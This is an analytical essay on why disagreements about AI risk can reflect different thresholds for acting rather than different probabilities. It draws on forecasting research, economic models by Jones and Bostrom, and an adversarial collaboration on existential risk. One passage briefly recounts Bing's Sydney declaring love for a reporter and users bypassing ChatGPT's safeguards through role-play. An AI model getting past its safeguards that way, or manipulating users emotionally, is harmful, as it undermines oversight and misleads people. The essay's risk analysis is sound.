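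Forecasting skill matters even to very cautious people, though the table also suggests why they might be unimpressed by it. At a hit rate of 50% or 84%, superforecasters' false-alarm rate is 15 to 17 percentage points lower than regular forecasters', but at 99% it is only 6 points lower. The difference in misses is more important to someone who thinks a miss is catastrophic. If both groups have a false-alarm rate of 90%, regular forecasters miss 3.7% of dangers and superforecasters miss 1.1%, a reduction that such a person should value highly.

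Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, asked what practical difference it would make to change the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. The change matters only for actions whose threshold, p*, lies between those two figures, where a miss is about five or six times as bad as a false alarm. Few decisions are likely to fall in such a narrow range. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen an easier case, in which a president in autumn 2019 raises their estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That change matters for every action where a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Stockpiling masks might have been worthwhile at either figure, while a more expensive measure might have been worthwhile only at 10%.

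### Can extreme precaution do without probabilities?

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accept that some claims about risk are frivolous, and they limit their case for precaution to processes that multiply and threaten a whole system. Unlike a car crash, which doesn't usually cause another, an infection causes more infections, so an epidemic can grow far beyond what an individual's daily risk of death would suggest.

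Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can identify frivolous claims without judging probabilities. If nobody could, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Taleb's restriction to multiplying processes partly answers this objection because it excludes car crashes without any forecast. But with a new technology, people may disagree about whether a process would multiply. Someone who takes the danger from a new virus seriously but dismisses that from a particle accelerator has judged the second much less likely, even without stating a number.

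Taleb and colleagues argue that uncertainty can be a reason to act sooner, and a simple example supports this. If an epidemic grows continuously at 10% a day, the number of cases multiplies by about 400 in 60 days. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the average rate is still 10%, but cases multiply by about 20 at the lower rate and 8,100 at the higher one. The expected number of cases is then about ten times as large as when the rate is known to be 10%. A planner who becomes less sure of the growth rate should therefore be more willing to take early precautions. But this reasoning relies on probabilities for the growth rates, so it supports including uncertainty in the calculation rather than abandoning the calculation.

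They also say that someone who doubts a pilot's skill should get off the plane. That is good advice when another flight leaves in an hour, but it may be bad advice when the plane is the last one out of a war zone, because the doubt about the pilot is the same but getting off is much more dangerous.

Their objection to cost-benefit analysis is harder to answer. A player who dies at Russian roulette can't play again, so the average winnings of a large group of players are a poor guide to the prospects of someone who keeps playing. Even a 1% chance of ruin each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. A decision-maker who weighs each year separately, without counting the later years that ruin would also destroy, will set p* too high.

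That justifies a very low p*, but not a p* of zero. A precaution can also risk ruin, for instance if giving up a technology leaves a society unable to stop some other disaster. If ruin counts as infinitely bad, both options have an infinite expected loss, and the only way to choose between them is to compare their probabilities of ruin.

However, an official who sets a very low threshold for acting doesn't need a precise probability. If the threshold, p*, is 0.1%, the official would act whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 10%, and so can act without waiting for forecasters to agree. The official still needs to know that the probability is above 0.1%, and forecasters may find that harder to judge than whether it is 40% or 60%.

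### Losses with no typical size

Taleb's other main objection is that an event's probability can be a poor guide to the harm it does. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise and yet has bet on a fall. The trader is consistent. If the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 10%, it falls by 1.2% on average, so betting on a fall is better even though a rise is more likely.

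For many kinds of disaster, the problem is worse because losses have no typical size. They follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is roughly proportional to x^(−α) when x is large. A smaller tail exponent α makes enormous losses more likely. Doubling x divides the probability by about eight when α is 3, but only by about two when α is 1.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, used data from the past 2,500 years to show that pandemic deaths have an extremely fat tail, with an estimated tail exponent α below 1. If losses have no upper limit, a tail that fat makes the average loss infinite, and the average of past events will never converge, however many are collected.

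Suppose forecasters estimate the probability P(K) that a loss will exceed some threshold K. Taleb and colleagues write the part of the expected loss that comes from such events as

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term treats every event as if it just reached the threshold, and the integral adds the losses above the threshold. For a pure power law with α above 1, the average loss in an event that exceeds K is K × α/(α − 1). That is 1.5 times K when α is 3, but 7.7 times K when α is 1.15.

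This affects p* through b, the extra loss from a miss. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of at least 99. Someone who takes b to be 99 will act once the probability reaches 1%. But if α is 1.15, the average loss is about 760, and the person should act at 0.13%. They would wait too long even if the estimated probability of the event were exactly right.

If α is 1 or less, b becomes infinite and p* falls to zero, which would justify any precaution against any such event. But a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive. Suppose α is 0.5, every pandemic kills at least 1,000 people, and none can kill more than 8 billion. The average is then about 2.8 million deaths, although half of pandemics kill fewer than 4,000 people and 98% kill fewer than the average. If the limit were 4 billion, the average would fall to 2 million. With an upper limit, b is finite and p* is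 above zero, but both depend heavily on events larger than any in the record.

*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) says that yes-or-no predictions capture most real-world exposures poorly. Taleb and Tetlock now disagree about what it implies. Tetlock thinks it recognised that the two approaches are complementary, while Taleb thinks it said the opposite about fat-tailed quantities.

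In the 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that skill at predicting P(K) gives no information about G(K). If the shape of the tail stays the same, halving the probability of a war with more than a million deaths also halves the expected deaths from such wars. The claim is more reasonable when the shape can change. As they point out, large losses can become rarer but so much larger that the expected loss rises. A correct forecast of the lower probability would then be falsely reassuring. Decision-makers need an estimate of the tail as well as a probability, but tournaments on yes-or-no questions provide only the probability.

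AUC doesn't depend on the size of the losses. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge a further worry, that AUC becomes unstable and eventually meaningless when tails are fat, but whether a pandemic kills more than a million people is a yes-or-no question, and the hit rate on such questions is an ordinary proportion that stabilises as cases accumulate. Taleb himself says that such probabilities are relatively easy to estimate because they can't go below 0 or above 1. By contrast, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that experts' errors appear to have very fat tails when they predict quantities, so averaging their predictions may not help.

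AUC can measure discrimination, but it is a poor measure of how much harm a forecaster would prevent. If nine disasters kill 1,000 people each and a tenth kills a million, a forecaster who predicts only the nine smaller ones has a hit rate of 90% but has warned of less than 1% of the deaths. One who predicts only the largest has a hit rate of 10% but has warned of about 99% of the deaths.

### Measuring skill at forecasting rare events

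Rarity is a separate problem from fat tails. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They say neither side knows how rare an event must be before those benefits disappear, because nobody had tested their methods on extreme risks. Their tournaments can't settle this, since they used questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%.

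Weather forecasters have a better record to work with. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, examined 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They defined an event as rainfall above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, events became rarer, and both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate fell towards zero. Forecasts with a hit rate close to zero may still have skill, because they might produce far more hits than guessing would.

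Ferro and Stephenson therefore proposed a measure of how quickly performance declines, the extremal dependence index:

EDI = (ln F − ln H)/(ln F + ln H)

Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates and gets an EDI of 0, while a perfect forecaster gets 1. At Eskdalemuir, an earlier version of the index, which has the same limit for rare events, levelled off near two thirds. When the EDI is exactly two thirds, the hit rate H is the fifth root of the false-alarm rate F.

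| False-alarm rate | Hit rate with an EDI of 2/3 | Hit rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 16% | 0.01% |

The hit rate falls from row to row, but the advantage over guessing grows from 40 times to almost 1,600 times. So discrimination needn't fall to chance as events become rarer, at least for a physical system that forecasters observe every day. Rainfall forecasts don't show whether the same is true of wars or pandemics.

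A symmetric version of the index, SEDI, stays the same if the labels "danger" and "safe" are swapped:

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]/[ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

For rare events, the extra terms are close to zero and the two indices nearly agree. Both account for false alarms. The earlier version used only the hit rate and the base rate, so it gave a perfect score to a forecaster who predicted the event every time. That would have made it useless for judging people who sound the alarm very readily.

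But the new indices don't fully separate skill from the criterion. On a standard ROC curve with a d′ of 2, EDI is 0.65 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 0.49 at 0.01%, although discrimination is the same. Ferro and Stephenson recommend first adjusting the forecasts so that the number of alarms equals the number of events. This is easy with rainfall forecasts, which are amounts whose cutoff can be moved, but impossible for someone who has only ever said "danger" or "safe". A precautionary adviser would have to give graded warnings before anyone could compare their skill with a superforecaster's in this way.

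No index can make up for a lack of cases. Scores tend to become uninformative for rare events, and scores based on a few past events have large sampling error. In an earlier paper, Stephenson and his co-authors distinguished these two problems and addressed only the first. EDI and SEDI also count a disaster that kills a million people the same as one that only just passes the threshold, so they don't account for fat-tailed losses.

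Successful warnings can also damage a forecaster's record. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, then a leading US public health official, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo say he was describing what could happen if people did not act, and that nobody should score his warning as a forecast. If people act on such a warning and the danger passes, a simple tally counts it as a false alarm.

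Even choosing a scoring rule for probabilities involves a judgement about which errors matter. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 0.1%. On average, the Brier score penalises this error exactly as much as saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, penalises the first error nearly 90 times as much as the second. Both scores reward honest forecasts, but someone preparing for rare disasters has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score. Tetlock and colleagues accept that forecasts of extreme risks need scoring rules suited to what decision-makers care about. Decision-makers would then influence which errors forecasters try hardest to avoid, even if the forecasters never say when to act.

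## How can a difference in threshold pass for a difference in probability?

A forecaster can give a minister a probability and leave the minister to apply a threshold for acting. In public arguments about AI, the same person usually judges the probability, applies the threshold and announces only the result, such as support for a pause. Listeners have to guess the probability. They may assume that people who sound the alarm think catastrophe more likely than people who don't, but those sounding the alarm may only have a lower threshold.

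### Ana, Ben and Cem

Suppose someone proposes halting the training of the most powerful AI systems for several years. Ana puts the chance of catastrophe without a halt at 2% and would support a halt if the chance were 1% or more. Ben puts the chance at 10% but would support a halt only if it were 20% or more. (They are not the forecasters of the same names.) Ana therefore supports the halt and Ben doesn't, although he thinks catastrophe is five times as likely as she does. Cem puts the chance at 20% and has the same threshold as Ana, so he also supports the halt, although his probability is ten times hers.

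Since p* is a/(a + b), Ana's threshold means that she considers a miss 99 times as bad as a needless halt. Ben considers it only four times as bad.

An onlooker who assumes that everyone has the same threshold will conclude that Ben thinks the danger is less likely than Ana does, and may try to persuade him that it is real. But if they swapped estimates, Ben would still stay silent at 2% and Ana would still sound the alarm at 10%. They would still disagree about the halt if they agreed on any probability between 1% and 20%.

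Ana and Cem seem to agree, but new evidence could lead them to disagree. The table shows what happens if all three accept evidence that triples the odds of catastrophe, or evidence that cuts those odds to a third.

| | p* | Now | Odds tripled | Odds divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 2%, alarm | 5.8%, alarm | 0.7%, silent |
| Ben | 20% | 10%, silent | 25%, alarm | 3.6%, silent |
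| Cem | 1% | 20%, alarm | 43%, alarm | 7.7%, alarm |

Alarming evidence would lead Ben to agree with Ana and Cem. Reassuring evidence would lead Ana to agree with Ben, leaving Cem as the only one who disagrees, even though Ana and Cem have the same threshold.

Critics of chatbots also disagreed in this way. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described two camps that both wanted generative AI shut down but agreed on almost nothing else. One worried about bias, misinformation and corporate greed, the other about the destruction of all life on earth. Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, could follow the argument that GPT was dangerous because it worked so well. He had more trouble with people who called it defective and still found it terrifying. In *Quips are what I've got*, posted that April, he told one such sceptic that if language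 models were mere "stochastic parrots", there was no reason to pause their development.

His reply is effective against someone who wants a pause to prevent extinction. But a defective product can still mislead people, and a critic who fears that is estimating the probability of a different harm. In a podcast whose transcript Aaronson posted, the psychologist Gary Marcus called extinction not particularly likely but thought that machines we can't control might well cause "mayhem". If one person gives a 2% probability of extinction and another gives a 30% probability of mayhem, they may not disagree about either.

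People also make different assumptions about what everyone else will do. The probability to compare with p* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the measure. When the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks readers to estimate the risk from rogue AI, he tells them to assume that relevant regulation stays the same. Without that instruction, someone might think that catastrophe has a 20% chance if governments don't regulate, but report a risk of 4% because she is 80% confident that they will regulate and remove the danger. If her threshold for regulating is 10%, she will sound like an opponent of regulation, although her estimate is low only because she expects regulation to happen.

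### A threshold for each measure

A person's threshold for acting on AI, p*, varies with the action, because it depends on the harm the action does and what it achieves. Suppose a miss is 1,000 units worse than a hit. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, as it might with a rule that companies must report accidents, p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If it does 100 units of harm, as it might with a long halt, p* is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support the reporting rule and oppose the halt, so they will look worried in one debate and sceptical in the other.

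These figures assume that both measures are certain to work. More generally, let k be the cost of a measure, L the loss from a catastrophe and e the probability that the measure would prevent it. Taking the measure saves e × L if the danger is real and costs k either way, so a is k, b is eL − k, and

p* = k/(eL)

In the example, L is 1,001 for the cheap measure and 1,100 for the expensive one, because a hit includes the cost of the measure.

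| Chance that the measure works | p* if it costs 1 | p* if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |

If the expensive measure has less than one chance in eleven of working, it isn't worth taking even when catastrophe is certain. A person can therefore be very pessimistic about AI and still oppose a halt.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Developers might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, or governments might exempt military projects. Computing hardware might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. For someone who thinks a pause would make catastrophe more likely overall, e is negative, and no probability of catastrophe justifies the pause.

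The threshold for supporting a measure also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units, a reporting rule causes a loss of 1 and prevents a fifth of catastrophes, and a halt causes a loss of 100 and prevents four fifths. The halt is better than doing nothing if the probability of catastrophe is above 12.5%, but better than the reporting rule only if it is above 16.5%. At 14%, the expected loss is 140 units with no measure, 128 with the halt and 113 with the rule. Someone who rejects the halt at 14% may therefore do so because they prefer the rule, but they should vote for the halt if the only alternative is doing nothing.

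Ben, too, might support a less drastic measure than the halt. If a false alarm did a hundredth as much harm as it would with the halt, and a correct alarm prevented a tenth as much, his threshold would fall from 20% to 2.4%, well below his probability of 10%.

### Where the numbers come from

A person's probability depends on their prior, their evidence and how diagnostic they think that evidence is (its likelihood ratio). Their threshold depends on how bad each kind of error would be and how likely the measure is to work. When Aaronson argued against shutting down GPT, he and his critics disagreed about several of these.

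Aaronson and the critics had much of the same evidence. The chat mode of Microsoft's search engine Bing, codenamed Sydney, had declared its love for a reporter, and users had got around ChatGPT's safeguards by asking it to play a character without any. Critics took such failures as a sign that OpenAI would have little hope of controlling GPT-6 or GPT-7. Aaronson pointed out that ChatGPT had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody. They disagreed partly about how strongly the failures indicated danger. Suppose two people start with a 1% probability that the technology is dangerous. If one thinks such a failure is ten times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is harmless, that person's probability rises to about 9%. If the other thinks it is only twice as likely, theirs rises to about 2%.

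Aaronson's prior also differed. Many arguments for catastrophe rely on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. He accepts that such a machine is possible but thinks it would take some effort to keep great intelligence so separate from good values.

He compared AI's critics to the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. In his view, those activists made nuclear power so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuels, which contributed to climate change. He also worried that if people called every rude or mistaken chatbot answer a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening to warnings about AI safety. Both effects would make a false alarm more harmful. Finally, he doubted that anyone could ban language models without either government force or lasting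 social pressure.

A reader who knew only that Aaronson opposed a shutdown couldn't tell which of these judgements led him to that position. He might have changed his mind after a serious accident, or after someone proposed a less burdensome and more practical restriction.

### Two figures of 2%

Unusually, Aaronson has published an explicit threshold. In the same post, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

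This is the p* above which he would give up those answers to avoid the risk. If 2% is the most he would accept, the catastrophe is 49 times as bad for him as learning the answers is good. He reached the figure by introspection, not from a model. It also depends on an enormous prize, since he is certain to get the answers unless the catastrophe happens. If AI had only a one-in-ten chance of delivering them, the same values would imply a threshold of about 0.2%, leaving aside AI's other benefits and harms.

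The second comment on the post used the Faust parameter correctly, as a threshold rather than a probability. The commenter argued that nobody could reasonably put the probability of AI catastrophe below about 30%, so someone with a Faust parameter of 2% was inconsistent in wanting to continue. Aaronson could have replied by defending a lower probability or a higher threshold.

In March 2023, Aaronson wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that some people had taken his Faust parameter, which is a threshold, for his estimate of the probability of catastrophe, though he "never actually said as much". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had asked him why his probability was "merely" 2%. Aaronson then stated a probability for the first time in the exchange, and it was also around 2%.

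Later that month the blogger Scott Alexander published a list of well-known people's probabilities of AI catastrophe and gave Aaronson's as 2%. This probably isn't an example of the confusion, because Aaronson had by then given 2% as a probability, and Alexander could have been repeating it correctly.

The list does leave out the question Aaronson had asked himself when he gave 2%, which was whether the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a much higher probability to an existential catastrophe of some kind in the coming century, and expected AI to be involved in any such event because it would be involved in everything. He could therefore have given a much larger number, with the same beliefs, in answer to a broader question about AI and catastrophe.

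Taken literally, Aaronson's two figures put his probability right at his threshold, so comparing them couldn't decide what he should do. He favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution", partly because he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it. The Faust parameter doesn't include that benefit.

### Deriving an acceptable risk

Economists can derive a threshold from assumptions about what people value. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

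yearly risk × v < 10%

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the first at around $250,000 for Americans and the second at around $40,000, so v is about 6. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% of consumption, which exceeds the gain, and people should switch the AI off immediately. If the risk is 1%, the loss is only 6%, and they should let the AI run until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

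How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. These results assume a yearly risk of 1%. With γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 2%, people should not run the AI at all. Jones says that both yearly risks are completely made up, but they show how much can depend on a small difference in probability.

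In a second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI, and the only alternative is to give it up. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk when γ is 2, because well-being then has an upper limit. In Jones's units, life today is worth 6 and life with infinite consumption is worth 7, so a jump from one to the other would justify a risk of at most one in seven. But even without AI, ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people closer to the limit. With the discount and death rates Jones assumes, this halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

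Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. If AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk with a γ of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. An extra year of life keeps its value as people get richer, so it can compensate for a risk of death in a way that more consumption can't.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the threshold. When Jones gives later years more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with a γ of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weighting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives mean more people alive at any time and the model counts all of them. In a simpler example, if births stay constant and AI doubles lifespans, the population doubles. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being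 would then accept a 50% risk of extinction.

Jones leaves out the options of waiting and of paying for safety research. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. As he notes, many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the thresholds. His slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) list a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. Such spending is much less drastic than giving up AI, so it could be worthwhile at a lower probability.

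### From 97% to 2%

Bostrom derives a much higher threshold. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age's death rate, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy as long as

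(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 97%.

This result comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be one third, or two thirds if life also became twice as good. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it leaves out future generations that extinction would prevent. It also gives the thousandth extra year the same weight as the first. When Bostrom gives later years less weight, the best policy becomes somewhat more cautious.

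The 97% also depends on the choice being between now and never. In the next version of the model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. With m₀ for the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r for the rate at which the risk from AI falls, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies launching once that risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

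Waiting has a cost, because about 2.5% of people die each year. It also has a benefit, because the launch becomes safer.

| Alternative to launching now | Highest risk at which to launch now |
|---|---|
| Never launching | 97% |
| Waiting while the risk falls by 1% of its value a year | 69% |
| Waiting while it falls by 10% a year | 19% |
| Waiting while it falls by 50% a year | 3.4% |

The person making the choice has the same values in every row. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that person should wait more than nine years, although 50% is far below 97%. The 97% comes from only one row, so quoting it as the risk that Bostrom would accept ignores the rest of the table.

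Someone who cares about the survival of humanity, and not about how long its present members live, loses much less by waiting. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Bostrom's formula shows why. Suppose humanity has a 0.2% chance each year of going extinct from other causes, and safe superintelligence would remove that danger. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the threshold drops from 19% to about 2% when this 0.2% replaces the personal death rate of 2.5%. An elderly head of a company and a government concerned with future generations could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still have thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

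Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, which suggests a serious objection to the 97%. On that reading, killing 97% of people outright and giving the other 3% another 1,400 years each would count as an improvement, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that average life expectancy is too narrow a measure for such a decision.

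Bostrom doesn't present the threshold as a recommendation. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and according to the opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, other important factors would affect which timeline is best. In the discussion of the paper, he adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does go further than the formula when he summarises a possible practical lesson as moving quickly towards advanced AI and being prepared to slow down just before deploying it.

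### A probability heard as an alarm

In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that such figures, which researchers had discussed for years as "p(doom)", were causing panic outside the companies. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm.

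Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison is effective because everyone already has a threshold for aeroplanes, far below 10%. Passengers can take another plane or stay at home, so they give up little by refusing to fly. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. A patient who will soon die without the operation may reasonably accept a 10% chance of dying during it.

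Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% and still compare AI to either the aeroplane or the operation. The aeroplane comparison suggests that people would lose little by refusing AI, while the operation comparison suggests that they would die. The comparisons therefore imply different thresholds, though each can sound like a claim about how dangerous AI is. Both leave out that a few companies would be taking the risk for everyone, including people who would refuse the flight or the operation.

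Hubinger's figure also doesn't show what he would do about the risk. He supported the warning of a colleague who had resigned, while leading a team at the same company. Someone in his position might have a threshold above 10% for stopping AI, or might favour stopping it but think that leaving the company wouldn't help. The other figures Axios lists are not all about the same outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has given a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

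A doctoral researcher who works on AI risk has proposed setting the thresholds before estimating p(doom). People would first work out at which probabilities their decisions would change, then gather rough estimates from experts and models. If every plausible estimate falls between the same two thresholds, further work on the probability can't affect the decision, so they can stop. Otherwise they would break the problem into smaller questions and study those most likely to change what they do.

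Choosing thresholds first would save Ana and Ben a lot of argument. If the plausible probabilities run from 2% to 10%, they are all above her threshold and below his, so the two should discuss the downsides of a halt and whether it would work. Choosing first would also make it harder for people to adjust their thresholds later to fit a policy they already prefer.

Thresholds can be as uncertain as probabilities. In Jones's second model, if γ is 2, someone who puts the risk at 10% should give up AI if it brings only faster growth, but should adopt it if it also halves the death rate. Narrowing that person's estimate to between 8% and 12% would change neither answer. Finding out whether AI would extend people's lives could change the decision without changing the estimate of how likely AI is to kill them.

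## How much of the AI-risk dispute is about thresholds?

In our invented example, Ana and Ben disagree about halting AI because their thresholds differ. Real people who disagree about AI may differ mainly in how likely they think catastrophe is. To find out, we need to know both the probability each person gives and what they would do about it. A 2023 experiment provides good evidence on the probabilities and a little on the thresholds.

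### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for worrying about AI.

The institute then ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). In the tournament, the sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected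 them to put it above 10%. *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. For eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

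| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

After the discussion, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. People who take part in such projects often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

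The gap is therefore a real difference in probability, but much of its size comes from how participants were recruited. The organisers chose people because their probabilities were far apart, and the final medians differ by a factor of about 170. In the earlier tournament, which didn't select people this way, the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction differed by a factor of eight.

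### When the gap changes the decision

If the threshold, p*, is 1%, the median sceptic, whose final estimate was 0.12%, should oppose a measure that the median concerned participant, whose final estimate was 20%, should support. If p* is 0.1%, both should support it.

The participants also gave probabilities for less extreme outcomes. The last column of the table below shows the range of ratios, the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm, for which the two groups' medians lead to different choices. If the ratio is lower, neither median justifies acting, and if it is higher, both do.

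| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Choices differ if a miss is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 4 to 832 times as bad |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 2 to 99 times as bad |
| Any of a broader set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 1.9 to 12 times as bad |
| Any of that set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.5 to 2.3 times as bad |

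The broader set includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a very large fall in human well-being. A miss is less harmful if it leads to one of the milder outcomes, so the same measure has a higher threshold in the lower rows.

With the invented figures used earlier for how bad a miss and a false alarm would be, the threshold was about 0.1% for a rule that companies must report accidents and about 9% for a long halt. If everyone accepted those figures, the median participants on both sides would support the reporting rule but disagree about the halt. The agreement on the rule is fragile, because the sceptics' median is barely above 0.1% and up to five of the 11 sceptics could be below that threshold. The lowest final estimate would justify acting only if a miss were about a million times as bad as a false alarm.

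The two groups also disagree about when the danger will come, even though they nearly agree about its size over 1,000 years. The concerned group put most of it before 2100, whereas the sceptics gave medians of 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the millennium. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. Someone who expects the danger to come centuries from now can reasonably postpone an expensive measure until people know more, even if they think the total danger is just as great.

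### Sceptics who think 1% is high

Several sceptics objected to being treated as unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another said the risk looked low at a glance but was far too high given the stakes. A third thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Rosenberg and colleagues report that many sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high.

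These remarks suggest thresholds below 1%, at least for some measures. The third sceptic's comparison is close to the groups' actual medians for that outcome, 1% and 32%. If everyone shared this sceptic's threshold, a thirtyfold difference in probability would not change whether they supported a given measure.

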